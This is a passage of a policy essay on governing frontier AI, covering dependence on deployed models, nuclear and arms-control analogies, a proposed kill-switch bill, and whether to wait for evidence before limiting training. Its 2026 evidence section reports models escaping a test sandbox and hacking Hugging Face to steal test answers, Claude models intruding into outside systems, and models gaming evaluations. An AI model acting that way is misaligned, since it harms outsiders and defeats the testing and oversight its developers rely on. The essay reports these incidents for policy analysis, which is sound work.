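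The United States did the same with nuclear fuel in 2024, when it banned imports of Russian enriched uranium but allowed waivers until the end of 2027 because its power stations had too few other suppliers. Countries can restrict a technology they already depend on if the danger develops slowly enough to leave time for substitutes. That is more likely with a gradual chemical change in the atmosphere than with an AI model that might soon cause a disaster.

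Whichever argument governments find more convincing, both examples also suggest that they could shorten S by keeping older models running, contracting with a second supplier or training staff to work without AI. A shorter S reduces the damage from an accidental failure and makes a threat to switch the model off more credible.

### Warheads and power stations

The third argument is that dependence on AI makes it unlike warheads. Civilian services such as hospitals do not depend on warheads, so the superpowers could count and cap them without disrupting daily life. Dodge and Hochberg make a broad version of this argument when they call treating AI as a class of weapons a "category error", because AI is a general-purpose capability whose military and economic uses cannot be told apart.

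Dependence on AI in critical infrastructure is a sound objection to disarmament, because deleting every model above some level of capability would remove services along with dangers. It is a much weaker objection to a limit on new training runs, which can leave existing services alone, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does. A hospital could go on using a model trained last year. It would miss out on better models, and that loss would grow over time. Developers would also have to keep supporting old models that they would normally retire, and repair flaws in them with little new training. But neither problem would shut down existing services.

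The argument also relies on a comparison between AI and the wrong nuclear technology. Nuclear reactors produce about a tenth of the world's electricity and around two-thirds of France's. IAEA safeguards were designed for this industry, and inspectors check fuel at power stations that keep supplying homes. Nuclear governance has therefore always had to control dangerous material within a service that people need every day.

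Nuclear electricity is a closer comparison than warheads, but it differs from AI in two important ways. A reactor runs for a year or more on one load of fuel, so a customer cut off by its supplier has many months to find another, while a customer of a hosted AI model may have minutes. Power station fuel also can't be used in a bomb without further enrichment or chemical processing, whereas a model that serves a bank may be able to attack a bank without any change to its weights.

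### Japan without its reactors

Japan shows what happens when a country withdraws a technology that provides a large share of an essential service. In 2010 its 54 reactors supplied 25% to 30% of its electricity, depending on the measure used. The earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 stopped some of them at once and led to the meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi. Over the next fourteen months, the others shut down one by one for routine inspections and did not get permission to restart. Two reactors ran again between July 2012 and September 2013. After that Japan had no nuclear power for almost two years.

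Japan mostly avoided blackouts as its reactors shut down. Earthquake damage caused the rolling blackouts around Tokyo in March 2011. Utilities replaced the reactors by burning more imported gas, oil and coal, much of it in plants that had been running well below capacity. The share of electricity from fossil fuels rose from under two-thirds to almost nine-tenths. People also used less electricity. In the summer of 2011 the government ordered large customers around Tokyo and in the north-east to cut their peak demand by 15%.

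The government estimated that the substitutes added about 3.6 trillion yen to the fuel bill in the 2013 financial year, or roughly 28,000 yen ($280 at the time) per person. By 2014 households were paying about 25% more for electricity than before the disaster. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimated that higher prices led people to heat their homes less, and that this caused at least 1,280 deaths in the largest cities by the end of 2014.

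By the test used here, Japan relied heavily on nuclear power but, as a country, did not depend on it. Utilities had built enough plants to meet demand on the hottest afternoons, and many of those plants were idle the rest of the time, so they could replace the reactors. It also helped that the reactors shut down gradually. If they had all stopped on the same day in August, idle plants and voluntary savings might well have fallen short.

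An AI order could be much harsher than that if it covered every model above some capability at once, because it would also remove the rival provider's model that companies usually regard as their backup. The closest equivalent of an idle gas plant is an older, weaker model that the order does not cover, running on chips that somebody pays to keep available. Markets tend not to provide this, since an unused backup earns nothing. Governments could also adopt the gradual pace that Japan's timetable had by accident, applying a restriction service by service and leaving those with the longest S until last.

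### Attacks on data centres

Dependence on AI also widens the harm done if a government bombs a rival's data centres, which is the last resort under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Building data centres far from cities, as Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, would protect city residents from the strike itself, but it would not protect patients 2,000 kilometres away whose hospital runs its software in one of those data centres.

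People can die when a computer service is lost. In June 2024 criminals disabled the systems of Synnovis, a company that analyses blood samples for London hospitals. The hospitals postponed more than 10,000 appointments, and one hospital trust later found that delays from the attack had contributed to a patient's death. In March 2026 military drone attacks hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain, disrupting cloud services in the region. Neither case involved withdrawing AI, but both show that an attack can cause harm far from its site.

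The laws of war forbid attacks on civilian objects, and also forbid attacks on military targets when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. To apply these rules, an attacker would have to know which services a data centre supports, and even its owner's customers may not know that. The same cluster can train a model at night and serve hospitals by day. Governments could reduce the danger by requiring the largest training runs to take place at sites that serve no essential customers. Inspectors could also monitor these sites more easily. However, the separation would show an attacker which sites to target, so a government that feared attack might prefer to train its models at a site that also stores hospital records.

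### The AI Kill Switch Act

One bill in Congress takes dependence into account. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in July 2026 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). It would require the largest AI providers to maintain the ability to shut their systems down, and would let the secretary of homeland security order them to do so.

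The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers systems whose training and development used more than $100 million of computing, if the provider earns at least $500 million a year from them. After a "covered incident", the secretary could order the provider to stop the model, cut off users' access or suspend particular accounts. Covered incidents include unintended behaviour by an AI system that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of damage, sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, and an AI system hiding its abilities or actions from a monitoring system. A provider that disobeyed could be fined up to $20 million a day. It could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to comply in the meantime.

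When writing the general rules, the secretary would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and the option of a graduated response, including slowing a system, disabling one capability, or moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. This approach is more careful than the June order, which gave Anthropic no time to separate the customers it had to cut off from the rest.

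The bill has gaps, though. The duty to consider infrastructure applies to the rules but not to emergency orders, which only have to be proportionate to the incident, so a secretary acting quickly could repeat what happened in June. The duties also fall on the AI provider, which can keep an earlier version of its model running but cannot make a hospital train its nurses to work without one. The regulators of hospitals, banks and utilities would have to require such preparation, for instance by making operators switch off their AI for a day each year and report what failed. These drills would also provide the missing measurements of H and S.

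The third gap concerns open-weight models. The bill covers companies that offer a system to others through a hosted service or similar means. It would not cover a utility running a downloaded Chinese model on its own computers, and the developer could not switch that model off remotely.

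## Whether to wait for better evidence

The AI Kill Switch Act would let an official intervene once an AI system had killed people or resisted its operators. A limit on chips or training runs is useful only if governments impose it before either happens, when they cannot be sure the danger is real. Many researchers and politicians think governments should find out more first.

### The case for waiting

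In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes. He said the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Members of Congress had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes and disputes both statements, and also disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's view that estimates of the risk from AGI mean little because there are no past cases to check them against.

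If the sceptics are right, a limit on training would delay useful products without preventing any harm. Governments might also limit the wrong thing and then be slow to correct the mistake. In the 1990s, American export law restricted the strength of encryption in software sold abroad, so companies built a deliberately weak option into web browsers and servers. The US government lifted most of the restrictions in 2000, but the weak option stayed in much of the software. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could force connections to many websites to use it.

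### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem with waiting for evidence in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments can easily change its course but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and households have built so much around it that change is slow and expensive. Oil companies, for example, began selling leaded petrol in 1923. By the 1970s, when researchers measured what low levels of lead did to children's brains, manufacturers had long since designed engines and refineries around it. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

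Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions they could easily reverse and technologies that would stay easy to change. People often cite him in support of early regulation, but he did not advise governments to act on guesses.

The *International AI Safety Report* series applies a similar idea to AI, which it calls the "evidence dilemma". According to the 2026 report, AI capabilities grow quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report doesn't recommend a particular policy.

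Unlike petrol, AI changes while researchers are studying it. A developer may replace a model before a year-long study of it ends. Testing has also become less reliable, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. In 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons. They released the models with extra safeguards, acting on a danger they had not confirmed.

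For some dangers, waiting works well enough. If a bank's AI unfairly refuses loans, the first victims' complaints provide evidence for a new rule that protects later applicants. Waiting works badly when the first serious case may be a disaster. Casper and colleagues cite the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had flown successfully nine times before it broke apart after launch in 1986. Those flights had made engineers more confident in a design that was dangerous all along.

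### What "evidence-based" policy requires

In the month of Newsom's veto, seventeen researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024), which makes the moderate case for putting evidence first. They wrote that evidence of risk should meet a high standard before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. They wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, which is the harm a model adds beyond what someone could already do with, for instance, a search engine. They also proposed a blueprint that would match possible future conditions, such as a particular dangerous capability, with responses, so that people who disagreed about how likely a condition was could still agree on what to do if it came about.

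Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers study what is easy to measure, and many depend on industry funding. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies also used calls for more research to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues add that five of the seventeen researchers had ties to for-profit companies that their article did not disclose.

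Readers should know about those ties, but the ties do not refute the argument. The tobacco comparison is also limited. By 1965, when a doctor urged Congress not to act without more evidence, the US Surgeon General had already concluded from thousands of studies that smoking caused lung cancer in men. Nobody has comparable evidence that AI will escape human control. The comparison is a good reason to ask who benefits from delay, but it doesn't establish how large the danger from AI is.

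More usefully, Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive rules and process rules. A substantive rule limits what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient limits a food company. A process rule governs how they work, as a requirement to print nutrition facts does. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not always a decisive one. They see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence at little cost. They list fifteen process rules, including registering frontier models, having outsiders assess risks, documenting compute use and reporting incidents. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine of the fifteen and the United States one.

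Bommasani and colleagues had already supported transparency requirements and suggested a registry of capable models, so the two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. A cap on training is a substantive rule that would commit governments heavily. Neither paper settles whether governments should adopt one now, but both recommend measures governments could take while they decide.

California roughly followed this course. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts prediction, modelling and historical comparison as evidence, along with observed harm, and warns that early choices can set policy on a path that is hard to leave. Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53. The state had agreed on a process rule, mainly requiring disclosure, but not on limits.

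### A year's wait in numbers

Suppose a government suspects that a new kind of model is dangerous, and researchers will know for certain in a year. The government can impose controls now and lift them if the danger turns out to be imaginary, or it can wait for the answer. Its choice depends on five quantities, with invented values for four of them:

- *p*, the chance that the danger is real: 0.1
- *h*, the chance that a real danger causes harm before the year is over: 0.2
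- H, the size of the harm: 1,000
- C, the cost of lasting control if the danger is real: 50
- K, the cost of one year's control

If the government acts now, it pays K for certain and has a 10% chance of paying C afterwards, for an expected cost of K + 5. If it waits, it pays nothing unless the danger is real. In that case it either suffers the harm or imposes lasting control a year later. The expected cost of waiting is

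*p*[*h*H + (1 − *h*)C] = 0.1 × (200 + 40) = 24

Acting now is therefore cheaper if K is below 19. In general, the condition is

K < *p* × *h* × (H − C)

A limit that would cost 10 for the year is worth imposing even though the danger is probably imaginary, while one that would cost 30 is not. The result changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Most that a year's control may cost |
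|---|---|
| As above | 19 |
| The controls prevent only half of the first year's harm | 9.5 |
| Dependence on AI has already raised C to 400 | 12 |
| Dependence will raise C from 50 to 400 during the year unless controls stop it growing | 47 |
| Waiting teaches nothing | 19, but nobody ever learns whether to lift the controls |
| The government can never lift the controls | −26 |

The last row gives the strongest reason for caution about early controls. If controls are permanent, acting now costs K + 50, compared with 24 for waiting, so waiting is better even if the first year of controls costs nothing. Most cases fall between permanent controls and controls that are sure to be lifted if unneeded. If there is a chance *q* that unneeded controls stay in force, the limit of 19 on K drops by 45*q* and reaches zero when *q* is about 42%. A government that wants to act early therefore has good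 reason to make its rules easy to repeal.

If the government would learn nothing by waiting, it has to impose lasting control without proof, either now or next year. Acting now costs K + 50 and acting next year costs 69, so the limit on K is still 19. But a government that waits because the evidence is poor will have the same reason to wait next year. If the danger is real and has a 20% chance of causing harm each year, it has an 89% chance of causing harm within ten years. Good evidence would be worth 45 to a government that acts now, which is the cost of lasting control multiplied by the 90% chance that it isn't needed.

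Dependence on the models can strengthen or weaken the case for waiting. Where hospitals and banks already rely on them, lasting control would be disruptive even if the danger is real, so there is less to gain from protection in the first year. If that dependence has yet to develop and early limits would prevent it, waiting makes eventual control much more disruptive.

Estimates of *p* vary so widely that the choice of *p* matters more than any of these refinements. If *p* is 1%, the limit falls to 1.9, and if it is 50%, the limit rises to 95. Sceptics can also argue that *h* is low because a real danger would develop slowly enough to notice. The calculation also omits the risk that restricting new models early will prevent researchers from learning whether such models are dangerous.

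### Why states wait

Governments seldom restrict a weapon before at least one of them has it. In *Controlling Tomorrow* (2019, revised May 2026), Justin Canfil, a political scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that this is partly because they cannot foresee the harm and partly because of secrecy. The leading state keeps its technology secret so that others can't copy it, and others keep their own work secret too, so the leader can't judge how close they are. By the time it finds out, the technology is usually in use or nearly so, and the leader is in a competition it cannot win. Early limits therefore appeal only to a leader that has unusual foresight and suspects its lead will be short.

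Canfil sets this out in a formal model and tests it against data about early agreements since 1850 and two cases, weather weapons and systems for launching missiles from the deep sea. He returned to the subject in *The Opacity Trap* (2026), which Perry World House cites for a related obstacle, that governments want to stay flexible while they are still adopting a technology.

The argument fits AI fairly well, because estimates of the American lead differ widely. Officials who think the lead is long have little reason to negotiate, while those who think it is a matter of months should want to start at once. AI is more visible than a secret weapons programme because outsiders can test any model that a company sells or publishes, but they can't test the internal models that show who is ahead.

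Perry World House argues that analysts often overstate such obstacles. Armed forces absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement on military AI made now would cover capabilities that stay in flux for years rather than months. This is a good reply to the claim that early rules on military use will soon be obsolete, but it doesn't answer the same objection to a compute limit, which loses its meaning as training becomes more efficient.

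### What prompted nuclear controls

Governments adopted or proposed most nuclear controls after something had alarmed them:

| Event | Response | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, August 1945 | Baruch Plan, June 1946 (never adopted) | 10 months |
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Hotline, June 1963, and partial test ban, August 1963 | 8 and 10 months |
| India's test, May 1974 | Nuclear Suppliers Group's published guidelines, early 1978 | Nearly 4 years |
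| Discovery of Iraq's secret programme, 1991 | Additional Protocol, May 1997 | About 6 years |

*The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022) describes the first of these responses as immediate, but it came after well over 100,000 people had died. The later events were mostly warnings. India's test killed nobody, inspectors found Iraq's programme before it had produced a bomb, and the Cuban missile crisis ended without a nuclear war. This record should not be too reassuring, because the missile crisis could easily have ended differently.

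A few agreements came before any such event. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 banned military bases and nuclear explosions on the continent and let each party's observers go anywhere there at any time. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned putting nuclear weapons into orbit. The United States had exploded a nuclear bomb in space in 1962, but neither superpower had stationed one there. In both treaties, governments gave up things they did not have and did not much want, and inspectors in Antarctica had few secrets to discover. Governments badly want frontier AI, so these treaties are weak evidence that they would agree to limit it early. The treaties are a closer match for a ban on a use of AI that governments have little interest in, such as letting it launch nuclear weapons by itself.

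The Non-Proliferation Treaty was early in one respect, since it was chiefly about the many countries that had not yet tested a bomb.

Chatham House expects AI to follow the more common pattern. It says a durable system of governance may emerge only in a crisis, when inaction is clearly worse for governments than coordination. Until then, the United States sees no reason to bind its industry by treaty, China cannot accept outside access to its companies' model weights, and regulators have far less money and expertise than the companies. Governments also disagree about basic facts and about whom to trust to establish them.

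That forecast may be right, but there is still reason to prepare before the crisis. The test ban took only ten months after the Cuban missile crisis because negotiators had been working on one since 1958. The United States and Britain had proposed a draft of the partial ban in August 1962, two months before the crisis began. Governments had no comparable draft when they learned about Iraq's nuclear weapons program, and the Additional Protocol took six years. The Washington think tank CNAS (2022) likewise concludes that small steps today could prepare the ground for AI arms control later.

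### What 2026 has added to the evidence

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, examined the danger that Anthropic's models might act on aims their developers did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that catastrophic harm from this was unlikely as of July, as Anthropic had said, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities, not to safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk.

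In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the danger that AI might speed up AI research faster than people can manage. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's previous report on this danger did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a survey that provided little evidence about overall risk.

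The two later reviews give some support to waiting, since an outside group twice judged the present risk to be low. But those judgments depend on the models' limited abilities, so they become less reliable as the models improve. Anthropic's models are probably improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3, and that METR guesses about 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI.

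The assessment also shows that waiting a year might settle little. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed employees about fifteen times and examined internal data. Much of what they saw had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain too. The company then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers go faster. Canfil's argument applies to companies as well as states, since outsiders can't judge work that is kept secret to stop rivals from copying it. In the same month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting harder to measure.

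A security incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 provides a different kind of evidence. Two of its models, one of them unreleased, escaped a closed environment where staff were testing their hacking skills. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test. Nolan reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected it with the test. Sam Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

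The incident is good evidence that a capable model can harm outsiders while pursuing a narrow goal, without anyone telling it to. It is much weaker evidence that a model would try to take lasting control, since the two models involved were acting to improve a test score. The incident did little damage, and warnings of that kind prompted several nuclear controls.

Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests for similar cases and found three intrusions by its Claude models into other organisations' systems. Its staff had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error made this untrue. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August the company found a fourth case, from January, in records that the first search had missed. A later search of 481 million records found no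 others as serious. The evidence of the January intrusion had existed for about seven months before anyone noticed it, so waiting is not enough to produce knowledge.

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world lacks the means "to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause, only the ability to have one later.

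The signatories know more than outsiders about unreleased models, and slowing down would cost many of them money, so their concern deserves weight. But their employers could also gain from a rule that slows their rivals, and Altman said OpenAI helped shape the wording. The letter is better evidence that people in the industry consider the danger serious than of how likely the danger is. Its request also fits the calculation above, because preparing the means to slow down sacrifices much less than slowing down and is easy to reverse.

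### Reporting duties

The least burdensome middle course is to require developers to produce evidence. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), AI researchers from many countries ask governments to establish "evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" for frontier developers. California, New York and Illinois have begun to do so.

Casper and colleagues explain why relying on companies to volunteer is not enough. Lawyers warn companies against putting dangers in writing because a court may later read the document, so a company that investigates carefully can end up worse off than one that does not. A legal duty to document risks removes the less careful company's advantage. The law should also require companies to look for risks. If it only required them to report the incidents they knew about, Anthropic could have complied for months without finding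 its January case.

Outside evaluators can check what companies report. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team, and that Anthropic has no right to veto their risk analysis. Anthropic can presumably withdraw this access, but a legal right of inspection would prevent that.

### Conditional and staged limits

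A government can also decide now what it will do if certain evidence appears. Bommasani and colleagues proposed a blueprint for this, and AI companies have already made similar commitments. Two recent cases show where such commitments are weak. OpenAI has pledged to pause development if a model reaches its "critical" level of risk. Several outside experts told Fortune that the models in the Hugging Face incident may have reached that level, but as of late July OpenAI had not said whether they had. On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. METR thought it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

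In both cases the company that made the promise also judged whether the condition had been met. A government could give that decision to an independent body and specify in advance what will be measured and what the response will be. Otherwise the dispute over whether to act will turn into one over whether the condition has been met, with much more money at stake.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes how a government could regulate in stages, starting with a temporary pause on improving frontier models. It could then let training resume, but require companies to spend at least 70% of their compute on serving customers and a smaller share on safety research whose results they publish. The safety share would start at about 5% and rise to 25% if the arrangement worked. Alternatively, companies could use AI in their research only if its training had finished at least nine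 months earlier. Eventually, independent assessors would estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would cap that risk.

The nine-month rule may be the easiest for people who disagree to accept, because it restricts companies more as the danger grows, without anyone having to agree that a threshold has been crossed. If progress is slow, a nine-month-old model is nearly as good as a new one, so the rule barely restricts companies. If AI is rapidly improving itself, the older model is much worse than a new one, and the rule restricts them much more. Auditors would still need enough access to see which models researchers were using.

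The risk cap depends far more on judgement. The AI Futures Project uses 1% a month as an example. Three companies at that level would together have about a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe within 17 months. The group acknowledges that this is high by the standards for aircraft, but estimates that a race at full speed would be worse, at 75%. Assessors' estimates of such risks differ by large factors, so a cap would be hard to enforce fairly.

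### Expiry dates

An expiry date makes unneeded controls less likely to stay in force. In the worked example, this can decide whether early action is worthwhile. Supporters of a rule have to make their case again when it expires, and people who doubt the danger risk less by agreeing to a temporary rule.

Time-limited agreements have an old precedent in arms control. In 1899, governments at The Hague banned dropping explosives from balloons for only five years, because nobody knew how aircraft would develop. When they met again in 1907, airships and aeroplanes had begun to look useful. Germany, France and Russia declined to renew the ban, and all three bombed from the air in the First World War. The expiry date had made an early agreement possible, but it also allowed the ban to lapse as aircraft were becoming useful weapons.

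Legislatures sometimes make the opposite mistake. Congress set parts of the Patriot Act of 2001 to expire after about four years, then kept extending them until 2020. A limit on AI could avoid both problems if renewing it required a new technical assessment, and if the limit stayed in force for a fixed period while governments argued about the result.

### Joint technical testing

Rivals can study how to verify a limit before they agree to have one. The first attempt, on nuclear tests, was hurried. In the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet-bloc scientists met in Geneva for about seven weeks and concluded that some 170 land stations, with a few ships, could detect underground explosions down to about five kilotons. Within months, data from new American tests suggested that small explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the scientists had thought. The Soviet Union refused to reopen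 the question, and the two sides were left disputing a finding that had seemed settled.

The second attempt was slower but more successful. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a standing Group of Scientific Experts, made up mainly of seismologists from East and West. The group had no authority to negotiate a ban. Its members designed a system for exchanging earthquake data, which more than thirty countries tried out in 1984. The group repeated the exercise in 1991 and began a larger one in 1995. When governments negotiated a comprehensive test ban between 1994 and 1996, they based much of its monitoring network on this work. The treaty has still not taken effect, because the United States and China, among others, have not ratified it, but the network is operating and has detected all six of North Korea's announced tests.

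An AI group could work the same way. American and Chinese engineers could each carry out small training runs of known size and check whether the other side's methods gave the right answer. They could try to cheat under agreed conditions, as Daley suggests, and publish how often they succeeded. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects from the US–China dialogue would be a modest start.

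Secrecy is a bigger obstacle for engineers than it was for the seismologists, whose instruments recorded waves that had already passed through the earth. Engineers could reduce this problem by using models whose weights and training methods are already public, on chips that do no other work. But they would have less time. The seismologists had been meeting for almost eighteen years when treaty negotiations began, and the physics of an explosion did not change in that time.
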